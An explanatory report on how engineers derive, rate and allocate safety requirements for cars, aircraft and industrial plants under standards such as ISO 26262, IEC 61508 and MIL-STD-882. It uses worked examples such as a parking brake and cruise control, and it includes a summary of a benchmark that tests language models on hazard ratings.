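# The traditional process for deriving safety requirements, and where it breaks down for autonomous systems

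## What are the steps of the traditional process, and what do they take for granted?

A safety requirement states what a machine must do, or must never do, to keep people from harm. A car maker might require that the car not brake hard unless the driver calls for it or there is a confirmed obstacle. Engineers of cars, aircraft, weapons and industrial plants have long derived these requirements in much the same order. They start by describing what the machine is for, then work out how it could hurt someone, and end with tested hardware and software.

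Two specialists in the safety of self-driving cars, Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, reduced this order to five steps while asking whether it could serve for vehicles without a driver. In their account, engineers proceed as follows:

1. They write the functional requirements, a list of what the machine must do.
2. After a risk assessment, they annotate the list, marking the requirements on which safety depends.
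3. They allocate the marked requirements to safety-critical subsystems.
4. They design those subsystems.
5. They look for harmful interactions that nobody anticipated, and mitigate them by going through the cycle again.

### The basic terms

In this field, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A car whose brakes have failed is in a hazardous state, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on the hill, the traffic and the driver. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines hazard similarly. The standard defines risk as the combination of a possible accident's severity and its probability, so the same hazard can carry a large risk in one machine and a small one in another.

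The car industry defines hazards more narrowly. Under ISO 26262, the standard for car electronics from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a hazard is a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), a draft of one part of the next edition, still excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well the electronics work when they have no faults. The definition therefore doesn't cover a car that works exactly as its makers intended and still hits a pedestrian.

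The traditional process aims for acceptable risk rather than absolute safety. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) treats safety as a relative term, meaning a level of risk that an authorized person has accepted within the limits of cost, time and performance.

A functional requirement states what the system must do, whether or not safety depends on it. A safety requirement is one whose violation can lead to harm, and engineers derive it from a hazard. Some requirements are both, such as "stop when the driver presses the brake." A subsystem is a part of the machine that could be treated as a system itself, with predefined boundaries.

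That leaves verification and validation. Verification checks a product against its specification, while validation checks whether a product that meets its specification does what people need. The Department of Defense uses the terms this way when it tells contractors to verify that they have implemented each protective measure and to validate that the measure is effective. A system can pass every verification test and still fail validation because its specification was wrong.

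### The steps at work

Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a set speed and slows the car behind slower traffic. The functional requirements for a simplified version might be to hold the set speed to within 2 km/h, keep a two-second gap to the car ahead, brake no harder than 3.5 m/s², disengage as soon as the driver presses the brake pedal, and show the set speed on the dashboard.

Next the team identifies hazards, such as the car braking hard for no reason with a truck close behind, speeding up when it should not, or continuing to drive after the driver has tried to take over. The team rates the risk of each hazard and writes a top-level safety requirement to address it, which the car industry calls a safety goal. It then returns to the list and assigns integrity levels to its items, which set how much rigour the engineers must apply. Disengaging when the driver brakes gets a strict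 level, and the dashboard display gets a weak one or none.

"Annotate" slightly understates this step. Engineers who follow the standards start from the hazards and use them to add new requirements to their existing list, such as a limit on how long the car may brake without a second sensor confirming the obstacle.

The next step, allocation, divides the requirement to disengage when the driver brakes among the pedal sensor, the controller's software and the unit that applies the brakes. None of it goes to the display, so the display's developers can follow ordinary quality rules. Different teams, often at different suppliers, then design the safety-critical components.

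Now suppose the finished car drives onto ice. The driven wheels spin, and the traction control cuts engine torque to stop them. The car slows down, so the cruise control detects a speed below the set value and requests more torque. Each subsystem meets its own specification, but the two work against each other. Engineers call such behaviour emergent because it arises from subsystems acting together and appears in no subsystem's specification. The team fixes the problem by adding a requirement that the cruise control must switch off whenever the traction control intervenes. They mark the requirement as safety-relevant, allocate it (the traction control must now send a new signal), change the design and test again.

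Safety engineers in military aviation have made real discoveries like the one in the cruise control illustration. One engineer working on the PAVE LOW helicopter found that a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. According to the Air Force Safety Agency, the engineer then checked two other aircraft types that used the same system, and all three types stayed off certain low-level missions until the systems were corrected.

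### The V-model

Engineers usually draw the process as a letter V. They work down the left arm from broad requirements to detailed designs, write code and build hardware at the bottom, and climb the right arm by testing larger and larger pieces. Each level on the left has a partner at the same height on the right. For the cruise control, the pairs might look like this:

| Left arm: what engineers write | Right arm: how they check it |
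|---|---|
| What drivers and other road users need | Validation of the whole car in realistic driving |
| Requirements for the cruise control, with its safety goals | System tests of the complete feature |
| Architecture, and the allocation of requirements to subsystems | Integration tests of sensor, controller and brakes together |
| Detailed design of each subsystem | Tests of single components and software units |

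The V-model of ISO 26262 is valuable because it pairs each type of testing with a particular design or requirement document on the left arm of the V, which sets the criteria for passing. A finished set of tests is therefore evidence about the whole specification, not only about the bugs that testers happened to find. Koopman and Wagner contrast this with much software testing in practice, where people look for bugs by running the system, watching it fail, patching it and running it again.

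The drawing also shows a weakness. A misunderstanding at the top left about what the machine must do may not be found until the top right, after everything else is finished. If a document is missing from the left arm, the matching test on the right arm has no pass criterion.

### Where the process came from

Early aircraft designers relied partly on trial and error. They built an aircraft with the best knowledge they had, flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, fixed the problem and flew again. The textbook chapter *The History of System Safety* notes that this method, usually called fly-fix-fly, suited low, slow aircraft best. It did not suit nuclear weapons or space travel, which had to be safe the first time.

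People advocated the alternative well before there was a standard for it. In 1946 the engineer William Stieglitz told a meeting of the Institute of Aeronautical Sciences that "safety must be designed and built into airplanes", just like performance and structural strength. The US Air Force had reason to listen, because in the mid-1950s it was having more than 10 aircraft mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. Its ballistic missile division set up a system safety office in July 1960 and in April 1962 published BSD Exhibit 62-41, which the Air Force Safety Agency describes as the first system-wide safety specification. The specification required contractors to analyse and classify hazards systematically, and to address them, in order of preference, through safer design, safety devices, warnings or special procedures.

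A broader military specification followed in September 1963 and covered aircraft, spacecraft and electronics as well as missiles. Its successor, MIL-STD-882, dated 15 July 1969, applied to all the services and to a system's whole life. The first revision of that standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), made probability a regular part of the assessment. Engineers had previously classified hazards mainly by how bad the outcome would be.

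To assess whether a formal system safety programme reduces accidents, the Air Force Safety Agency compares two Navy fighters with somewhat similar missions. Through 1981, the F-4, which had no such programme, had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours. The F-14, whose airframe did have one, had 5.77, about 40 per cent fewer. The agency warns that this proves little, because the two aircraft also differed in technology, contractor and operating environment. Stieglitz had pointed out in 1946 that when an accident does not happen, nobody can show which design feature prevented it.

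Civilian industries adopted the same approach over the following decades. In 1996 SAE International, an engineering society, published ARP4754 and ARP4761, the guidelines that civil aircraft makers rely on. In 1998 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. The second edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), is intended both to help committees write standards for particular industries and to apply directly where an industry has none. Refineries and chemical works, railways, nuclear plants and factory machinery all have their own versions.

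The car industry's version is ISO 26262. The first edition, ISO (2011), covered passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms, and ISO (2018) added trucks, buses and trailers. Both civilian standards are being revised. Voting on the main part of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. A twelve-week ballot on a draft of Part 8 of ISO 26262 opened on 14 October 2026.

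### How sequential the sequence is

None of these bodies asks for the five steps to be completed in a single pass from first to last. The Department of Defense's own process has eight elements, from documenting the approach to managing risk over the system's life, which it calls a "typical logic sequence" in which "iteration between steps may be required". It also expects accident reports and users' experience to reveal new hazards after a system enters service, and someone must then formally accept the revised risk.

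The IEC's order is closest to the five steps. In the draft third edition, IEC (2025), the order is hazard and risk analysis, overall safety requirements, allocation of those requirements, building the safety-related systems, and validation, followed by operation and a phase for modification and retrofit. ISO lets companies tailor the activities of its lifecycle. IEC (2026), the IEC's standard for nuclear plants, explicitly allows lifecycles other than the ones it illustrates, as long as the project meets the requirements.

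The process is sequential in that a hazard leads to a requirement, the requirement is assigned to a subsystem, and the subsystem is designed to meet it. A team may repeat these steps dozens of times, even decades after the product first appeared. The B-52 bomber, for example, entered service in the 1950s. The Air Force Safety Agency recounts that during a later modification to carry cruise missiles, a system safety engineer found a hazard in the lugs that attached the missile. If only the front lugs retracted, the missile would break away with pieces of its pylon and badly damage the wing and perhaps the tail. The new equipment had created a new hazard, so the analysis had to start again from that hazard.

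The traditional process allows engineers to repeat steps to correct earlier mistakes, but it assumes that this repetition makes progress toward adequate safety requirements.

### Five assumptions

The traditional process produces a safe machine only if five assumptions hold. For most of the process's history, they held well enough that engineers had little reason to state them.

The process's first assumption is that people can write down the requirements beforehand. An engineer designing a cruise control knows what holding a speed means and can specify the permitted error as a number. Every later step depends on that ability, from the risk assessment, which needs a described function to examine, to the tests on the right arm of the V.

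The traditional process also assumes that engineers can tell the safety-relevant requirements apart from the rest. The Department of Defense calls a function safety-critical if its failure or incorrect operation will directly result in an accident in one of the two most severe categories, which start at permanent partial disability or the hospitalization of three people. Engineers mark requirements by how much rigour they need, because applying it everywhere is expensive. If every requirement deserved the strictest mark, the marks would no longer distinguish between requirements, and the whole machine would have to meet the standard of its most dangerous part.

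Then the marked requirements have to fit into a few subsystems. In a chemical plant, for example, one computer manages the reaction's recipes and adjustments, while a separate, much simpler device monitors the pressure and opens a relief valve at a fixed limit. Engineers can concentrate their effort on the simpler device because much of the plant's safety depends on it.

The fourth assumption is that unforeseen interactions are few enough for the repair cycle to end. Twenty subsystems form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, any of which could in principle misbehave together. Repairs can also create new problems; the Department of Defense warns that a measure optimised for one engineering discipline may create hazards in another. Suppose a design starts with N harmful interactions and each repair creates r new ones on average. The team should then expect to make N + Nr + Nr² + … repairs,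 which equals N/(1 − r) if r is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. Starting from 40 interactions, the team would need about 50 repairs if r is 0.2 and 400 if r is 0.9.

Even that calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the team finds every interaction. The Air Force Safety Agency calls the risk that remains unfound "unidentified risk" and says of it, "It's real. It's important. But it's not measurable." Accidents reveal some of this risk, and some is never discovered. In practice, a team stops looking when it no longer finds new interactions, though some may remain.

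Finally, the process relies on people to handle hazards that the design does not. For cars, this assumption is part of the risk assessment. ISO 26262 defines a hazardous event as one that could lead to an accident unless the driver acts in time to control it, and a hazard that most drivers could control receives a lower risk rating. When engineers cannot design a hazard out or block it with a device, the Department of Defense allows them to use warnings, then signs, procedures and training, all of which require someone to be present and heed them. It advises against relying on signs, procedures and training alone where the consequences could be severe.

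Koopman and Wagner judged the approach impractical for autonomous vehicles, and their objections begin at the annotation step. They proposed separating the most complex driving software from simpler safety functions, and thought that existing methods for safe software could still work for a vehicle built that way.

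## How does a risk assessment decide which requirements are safety-critical?

In the car industry, engineers decide which requirements are safety-critical through a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). A team works out how a function could go wrong and imagines each malfunction in traffic. It then rates how badly people could get hurt, how often cars are in that kind of traffic, and how likely people are to avoid the harm. A lookup table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D (strictest). A function with no ASIL is labeled QM (quality management), and its developers follow the company's ordinary quality rules.

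### From a function to its malfunctions

The team begins by defining the "item", meaning the function under analysis, its operating states and its boundary. The German car industry's association makes this the first of seven steps and notes that a HARA needs no detailed architecture (VDA, 2025). The team looks only at what the function does to the vehicle as a whole, so it can start before anyone has chosen a processor or written code.

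Where the team draws the system boundary affects the rest of the assessment. Schrade shows this in a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, which use electric motors instead of hydraulic fluid. In their first large-scale use, these brakes will work only on the rear axle, with hydraulic brakes still at the front, which greatly reduces the safety requirements on them. For a car with only electromechanical brakes, Schrade concluded from a HARA that the system must guarantee gentle braking to ASIL D.

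An electric parking brake is a good example. When the driver pulls a switch, motors clamp the rear brakes. The malfunctions, ratings and requirements below are illustrative and do not come from any manufacturer.

To find malfunctions, the team takes each function and goes through a set of guide words, such as "loss" or "too much", asking what each would mean for that function. The technique is called HAZOP (hazard and operability study). For the function "clamp the rear brakes when the driver pulls the switch", the result might look like this:

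| Guide word | Malfunction | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The motors do not respond | The parked car rolls away on a slope |
| Too little | The motors clamp weakly | The parked car creeps downhill |
| Too much | The motors clamp harder than necessary | Parts wear out early, with no immediate danger |
| Intermittent | The clamping force comes and goes | The parked car moves in jerks |
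| Not requested | The motors clamp while the car is moving | The car brakes without warning, and its rear wheels may lock |
| Stuck | The motors do not release | The car drags its brakes and overheats them |

Several rows lead to the same hazard, a parked car that moves, so the team merges them. Guide words help the team notice obvious failures, but they don't supply knowledge the team lacks. VDA warns that HAZOP works on software only if the team understands the function, its parameters and the possible consequences of a deviation.

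### Adding the driving situation

A hazard's risk rating depends on the driving situation, because the same malfunction can be deadly in some situations and trivial in others. 42how's *EPB Function Safety Note (20) Conclusion* (2021), from a trade site, says that casualties are likely if the parking brake engages by mistake on a highway, but that there is no risk of casualties if it can do so only below 10 km/h.

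The team therefore combines each hazard with driving situations, such as a straight motorway in heavy traffic or a wet bend at medium speed. Six hazards, four speed ranges, three road surfaces, four road shapes and three traffic densities make 864 cases. Teams shorten the list by dropping impossible combinations, such as driving at 130 km/h in a car park, and by rating only the worst of several similar cases.

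### Severity, exposure and controllability

The team gives each remaining case three ratings. The classes below come from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262:

| | Severity (S): how badly people get hurt | Exposure (E): how often the situation arises | Controllability (C): how many people can avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | 99 per cent or more |
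| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | 90 per cent or more |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | Once a month or more for an average driver | Less than 90 per cent |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the brake fails. The team assumes that the malfunction has already happened. A fault that nobody has ever seen can therefore get ASIL D, and an engineer can't lower the rating by showing that a component is reliable. In the US military's approach, by contrast, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability.

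Controllability covers everyone who might prevent the harm, including a following driver who brakes in time or a pedestrian who steps back. In an ordinary car, though, it comes mostly from the car's own driver, so removing that driver removes most of it.

ISO 26262 has a table with 36 cells to turn the ratings into a level, but there is a simple rule behind it. For S1 to S3, E1 to E4 and C1 to C3, add the three numbers:

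- 10 gives ASIL D
- 9 gives ASIL C
- 8 gives ASIL B
- 7 gives ASIL A
- 6 or less gives no ASIL

A zero in any column also means no ASIL. Of the 36 combinations, one leads to ASIL D, three to C, six to B and eight to A. The other 18 lead to no ASIL.

Adding the class numbers makes sense if each class stands for roughly ten times the risk of the class below it, because adding exponents of ten multiplies the quantities. The controllability classes fit this pattern well. At most 1 per cent of people fail to avoid the harm in C1, at most 10 per cent in C2, and more than that in C3. The exposure classes fit loosely. The severity classes don't really fit, because there is no agreed figure for how many moderate injuries equal one death.

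Under this rule, a hazard that could kill someone may receive no ASIL if the situation is rare enough and most people could cope with it (S3, E1 and C2 add up to 6). At the upper end of the scale, changing any one rating by one class changes the ASIL by one level.

### Rating the parking brake

Suppose the parking brake applies itself at motorway speed. The car slows abruptly, its rear wheels may lock, and a lorry behind may hit it. People could die, so the team chooses S3. Many drivers use a motorway on almost every drive, which gives E4. The team judges that between 90 and 99 per cent of drivers would keep the car straight and reach the hard shoulder without a collision, which gives C2. The ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C.

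In a car park, the same malfunction might at worst bruise someone, and nearly every driver could cope. S1, E4 and C1 add up to 6, which means no ASIL. The team keeps the strictest rating the hazard received in any situation and writes a safety goal with that rating: "The parking brake must not slow a moving car unless the driver has requested it (ASIL C)."

A safety goal describes behaviour and leaves the technical solution open, as in VDA's example, "The system must prevent the battery from overcharging." At this stage, the engineers haven't decided whether to protect the parking brake with a second speed sensor, a mechanical lock or something else.

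The team can now go back to its list of functional requirements and ask whether a fault in each one could violate the goal.

| Functional requirement | Could a fault here brake a moving car? | Mark from this goal |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp the rear brakes when the driver pulls the switch | Yes, if the controller registers a pull that never happened | ASIL C |
| Clamp automatically when the driver turns the car off and opens the door | Yes, if the controller wrongly concludes that the car is parked | ASIL C |
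| Hold the parked car on a 20 per cent slope | No | None |
| Light a lamp on the dashboard while the brakes are clamped | No | None |
| Keep the noise of the motors below a set limit | No | None |

The slope requirement will still get a mark, because the HARA also produces a safety goal against rolling away. If several goals affect the same requirement, the strictest level applies. The engineers also add requirements to meet the goals. For example, the controller must ignore automatic clamping commands unless two independent signals show that the car is standing still. In the next step, the engineers assign these requirements to subsystems and may split an ASIL between redundant parts.

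The level then determines how much work follows. *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the standard's methods for testing software units. Testing against the requirements is "highly recommended" at every level. Running the software and its design model side by side to compare their outputs becomes highly recommended only at ASIL C, and deliberately injecting faults only at ASIL D. If the team had rated the parking brake C1 instead of C2, the result would have been ASIL B, and the team would have had a weaker reason to run the side-by-side comparison.

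Khastgir and colleagues see a bias toward lower levels, because higher ones cost the industry more and the people who choose the ratings often work for the company that pays for the tests.

According to VDA, a HARA is complete once the team has evaluated every known hazard and covered it with a safety goal. If the team discovers another hazard during development, it must add another goal. A finished HARA therefore covers only the hazards the team has identified.

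### How process plants and aircraft reach their levels

Under IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, engineers first work out how much a safety function must reduce the risk. They estimate how often an accident would happen without the function, decide how often they could tolerate one, and divide the first figure by the second. Suppose pressure would burst a reactor vessel once every 10 years without the safety function, and the operator tolerates one burst in 5,000 years. The function must reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times the plant needs it, which puts it at safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

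| SIL | Risk reduction factor | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If a plant needs more protection than SIL 4 can provide, its engineers have to add a different kind of safeguard, such as a mechanical relief valve.

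In civil aviation, the assessment starts with the severity of each failure condition. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, classifies failure conditions as having no safety effect or as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The more severe the condition, the less likely it must be and the stricter the design assurance level, from E up to A. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable". Sassofia (2024), a training company that summarises the European rules, explains this as so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. Sassofia gives the upper limit as an average of 1 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion flight hours.

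The two descriptions agree reasonably well. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. At one failure per billion hours, the expected number of catastrophic failures from a single cause is 0.09 over the life of the fleet.

The limit of one per billion hours comes from a calculation with round numbers. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and gives each a hundredth of the total, which is one per billion hours. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, each just meeting its limit, the accident rate would be ten times the overall objective.

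Besides considering probability, aviation engineers must follow the fail-safe principle and assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is. The FAA also makes exceptions where it can't work out meaningful probabilities. For example, evacuations can happen in so many ways that the agency exempts some emergency exit and lighting failures from the general rule, and instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

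Numerical methods are hard to apply to software. Engineers can count how often a relay or a sensor wears out, but a programming error is there from the start and shows up whenever certain inputs occur. VDA says that reliable statistics on software errors are usually unavailable, and that no statistically sound failure probabilities exist for software functions. An integrity level therefore mainly governs how carefully people specify, write and test software. Meeting the level is good evidence of careful work, but it doesn't establish that the software fails less often than a given rate.

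### Would another team choose the same level?

Khastgir and colleagues tested this in a workshop with 12 practitioners from North America and Europe. Eight were functional safety specialists who had taken part in the international committee's discussions on ISO 26262, and the other four were engineers who applied the standard. The organisers split them into three groups of four. Each group had to agree on ratings for two events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals. In one event the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes when it shouldn't.

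The groups rated the same two events in four 25-minute rounds. The organisers reshuffled the groups after rounds 1 and 3, leaving one moderator at each table. Before round 3, they handed out rules for rating severity and controllability, based on factors such as speed, distance and the time left before a collision.

| Round | Rules | Pod hits a person | Pod brakes unintentionally |
|---|---|---|---|
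| 1 | No | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2 | No | QM, C and C | QM, A and A |
| 3 | Yes | Three different levels, up to two apart | Three different levels, up to two apart |
| 4 | Yes | Up to two levels apart | A, A and A |

In round 2, two groups of experts thought the collision needed the second-strictest ASIL, and a third thought it needed none. All three had chosen S3 for severity, so the difference came entirely from their ratings of exposure and controllability.

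The rules helped less than the last row suggests. All three groups settled on ASIL A for the braking event, but two had chosen S1 and one had chosen S2. ASIL A requires a sum of 7, so the group that chose S2 must have given a lower rating for exposure or controllability, which cancelled out the difference in severity. Controllability ratings varied more after the rules were introduced. Some of the rules were also strange. When hard braking was available and a collision was less than a second away, a pod travelling below 11 km/h was rated harder to control than one travelling at 11 to 16 km/h.

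Khastgir and colleagues had written no rules for rating exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but for the collision, exposure ratings varied more than either of the other ratings. Participants attributed the differences to experience and training, and one group thought that people from different cultures perceived severity and exposure differently.

Three groups and two events are far too few to estimate how often experts disagree. No group carried on without the rules, so nobody can separate the effect of the rules from that of extra discussion. The task was also probably harder than usual, because the participants had little information about the pod, only 25 minutes per round, and a standard written for cars with drivers. Still, they disagreed even though they had helped to discuss the standard itself.

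Engineers seem to agree much more when they review existing analyses using shared definitions. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 anonymised cases from real HARAs, produced in earlier workshops, to test language models. Two functional safety engineers first trained on the same definitions and borderline cases, then independently reviewed each case. They agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. This shows that people can learn to apply shared conventions consistently, but it is weak evidence that two teams starting from scratch would agree or that the conventions match the real risk.

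### Can language models do the rating?

All the SAFARI cases concern the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force when it shouldn't. The situations vary in factors such as road layout, weather, speed and surrounding traffic. Wu and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, three solved examples with each case and asked them to describe the hazard, rate it and write a safety goal. They tested each model on 1,000 cases, once asking for only the answer and once asking it to write out its reasoning first.

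GPT-5.5 achieved the best macro-F1 for the ASIL, 0.261 out of a possible 1. The F1 score for a level combines the share of cases assigned to that level that belong there with the share of the level's true cases that the model finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all the levels, so rare levels count as much as common ones. Accuracy scores were higher, reaching 53.3 per cent for one of the Qwen models, but many of the cases have no ASIL, so a model can gain accuracy by favouring that answer.

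Asking the models for written reasoning often made their ratings worse, and made them more likely to underrate risk, which is the more dangerous error. Of the cases that engineers rated ASIL A to C, the nine models overall wrongly rated 14.9 per cent as QM without written reasoning and 41.0 per cent with it. A program with a few fixed rules, which scored 0.171, outperformed 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on the ASIL and 13 on controllability.

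Wu and colleagues conclude that the models describe hazards plausibly but rate them badly. Their scores only partly support the claim that the descriptions are plausible. Most models were nearly perfect at naming the people at risk, but the best score for tracing how the situation leads to the accident was 0.200 out of 1. Another language model assigned these scores, which Wu and colleagues found correlated strongly with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 answers.

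The benchmark measures how closely a model matches one body of industrial practice on one malfunction, and labs have released stronger models since. It also suggests that controllability is the rating that causes the most trouble. In one case, a car was already slowing from 40 km/h at a junction when it malfunctioned, and a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead. The engineers chose S3, E4 and C1, which makes ASIL B, because the driver had room to react. The model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but chose C3, on the grounds that the driver could do almost nothing, which raised the event to ASIL D.

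## How are safety requirements allocated to subsystems?

Engineers allocate a safety goal by breaking it into smaller requirements and assigning each one to a part that can fulfil it. The goal applies to the whole car, but one company may make the parking-brake switch, another the motors and a third the software. Each company needs to know what its part must do and which integrity level its work must meet.

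### From a safety goal to a test

Under ISO 26262, engineers refine safety goals into functional safety requirements, and then refine those into technical safety requirements. *AD-EYE* (2019), a paper on using simulation to check safety concepts early, notes that engineers assign the requirements at each level to the parts the design has at that point.

A functional safety requirement states how the system must behave, especially after a fault, and leaves the choice of components open. It usually specifies a safe state, which is an operating mode without unreasonable risk, such as full operation, reduced operation or switched off. It also sets a time limit for the system to detect the fault and reach the safe state before the fault causes a hazardous event.

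*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) works through this step for the US road safety agency, deriving 198 functional safety requirements from eight safety goals. One requirement covers a faulty wheel-speed sensor. The sensor must report its fault to the control module, and the system must then switch off the antilock and traction functions and light an amber lamp, while the driver keeps the ordinary brakes. Becker and colleagues give a typical time limit of 150 to 250 milliseconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 5 to 9 metres. They left most of the exact limits "TBD" because these depend on the manufacturer's design.

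Technical safety requirements then say what particular hardware and software must do. For the parking brake from the previous section, one chain of requirements might look like this (all figures are illustrative):

| Level | Requirement | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | The parking brake must not slow a moving car unless the driver has requested it | Drive the finished car and inject false clamping commands |
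| Functional safety requirement | The parking brake must not lock the rear wheels while the car is moving; after a fault, the system must cut power to the motors within 200 ms | Connect sensors, controller and motors on a rig and time the cut-off |
| Technical requirement on software | Compare two speed signals every 10 ms, and withdraw permission to clamp if they disagree three times in a row | Feed the software conflicting signals |
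| Technical requirement on hardware | Disconnect the motors within 50 ms of losing permission | Measure the switching time on a bench, hot and cold |

Of the 200 ms limit, the software needs about 30 ms and the hardware 50 ms, which leaves 120 ms for delays in between. But the limit depends on the mechanics. The screw drive in a typical parking brake holds its position without power, so cutting the power stops further clamping but does not release the brake. The limit therefore works only if the motors need more than 200 ms to build up enough force to lock a wheel. Fitting faster motors later could violate the safety requirement even if the software stays the same.

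Traceability helps engineers catch such a change. They give every requirement a number and record which requirement it came from, which part fulfils it and which test checks it. An engineer who replaces the motors can follow the links up to the affected goals and across to the tests that the team must repeat. But a complete set of links doesn't prove that the lower requirements are enough. The software requirement above would still be linked to the safety goal even if both speed signals came from the same sensor.

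### Sharing out the parking-brake requirement

Real parking brakes work together with the car's electronic stability control. *Parking brake* (Batagini, Moro Junior and Oliveira, 2025) describes the system as engineers at the supplier Bosch know it. If the driver holds the button while the car is moving, the parking-brake software requests braking from the stability control instead of simply clamping the rear wheels. The stability control then slows the car, usually with the hydraulic brakes, until the driver releases the button or presses the accelerator. It can also request that the parking brake engage, for instance after a crash or when a trailer sways.

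To find out which parts could violate a goal, engineers use a fault tree, which starts from the accident and works back to its causes, or a failure mode and effects analysis, which starts from each part and asks what happens if it fails. For the requirement that the parking brake must not lock the wheels of a moving car, and the goal behind it, the result might be:

| Part | What it must do | Level |
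|---|---|---|
| Switch | Report a pull only when two separate contacts agree | ASIL C |
| Wheel-speed sensors | Report whether the wheels are turning, and report their own faults | ASIL C |
| Brake controller | Refuse to clamp unless the car is standing still | ASIL C |
| Actuator: motor electronics | Never run the motors without a command | ASIL C |
| Actuator: gears, screw and caliper | Never jam or clamp by themselves | None, because they are mechanical |
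| Stability control | Slow the car on request without locking a wheel, and request clamping only when justified | ASIL C |
| Lamp showing that the brake is on | Nothing for this goal | None |

The parts marked ASIL C inherit that level from the safety goal. The wheel-speed sensors may already exceed it, because the antilock brakes also use them and Becker, Arthur and Brewer assigned ASIL D to the goal that covers wheel lock-up by the main brakes.

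The stability control appears in the table although it belongs to a different system. Its developers have to accept a requirement from someone else's hazard analysis, so someone has to tell them about it.

### Dividing up a failure rate

For hardware that wears out or breaks at random, engineers can allocate numerical targets as well as levels. They put the unwanted event at the top of a fault tree and connect its causes with gates. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the engineers add the probabilities (a good approximation when they are small). Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur together, so the engineers multiply the probabilities if the causes are independent.

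ISO 26262 suggests a target for ASIL C of fewer than one violation of the goal in 10 million hours from random hardware faults, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Suppose the team adds a lock-out to the parking brake, a separate circuit that cuts the motors' power supply whenever the car is moving. The lock-out has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being broken when the car needs it. The team might then divide the target as follows:

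| Way the wheels could lock | Calculation | Share per hour |
|---|---|---|
| The controller sends a false command and the lock-out is broken | 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The motor electronics switch themselves on and the lock-out is broken | 1 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A single fault causes the clamping and disables the lock-out | Estimated directly | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reserve | – | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

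The team can use the budget to negotiate. If the motor supplier can manage only 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, its share rises to 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the total exceeds the target. The team could then demand better electronics or a lock-out that is broken half as often. The better lock-out would halve the first two rows and bring the total down to 8.5 × 10⁻⁸.

The fault tree doesn't show that the lock-out would also disable a backup. Batagini and colleagues describe the parking brake as a backup for stopping the car if the hydraulic brakes fail, but a circuit that blocks clamping while the car moves would prevent this. The team would therefore need an exception, and whatever triggers the exception would need its own safety requirement.

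### How civil aviation passes levels down

Aircraft engineers start with the functions of the whole aircraft. They rate each function by the worst effect of its failure, assign it to a system such as the flaps, and then divide the system's requirements among individual pieces of hardware or software, called items. Forsberg, Mårbring Isaksson and colleagues, who included engineers from the aircraft maker Saab, demonstrate this with a flap system in *Elaboration of Safety Requirements* (2013).

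Losing the flaps counts as "major" in the example, but moving them wrongly could be catastrophic. The limit for each catastrophic event is 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, stricter than the usual 10⁻⁹. A single computing lane (a processor with its own inputs and outputs) fails roughly once in 100,000 hours, so the engineers put two lanes in each flap computer, one to command the flaps and the other to monitor the first. If the lanes fail independently, multiplying 10⁻⁵ by 10⁻⁵ gives 10⁻¹⁰, which is right at the limit.

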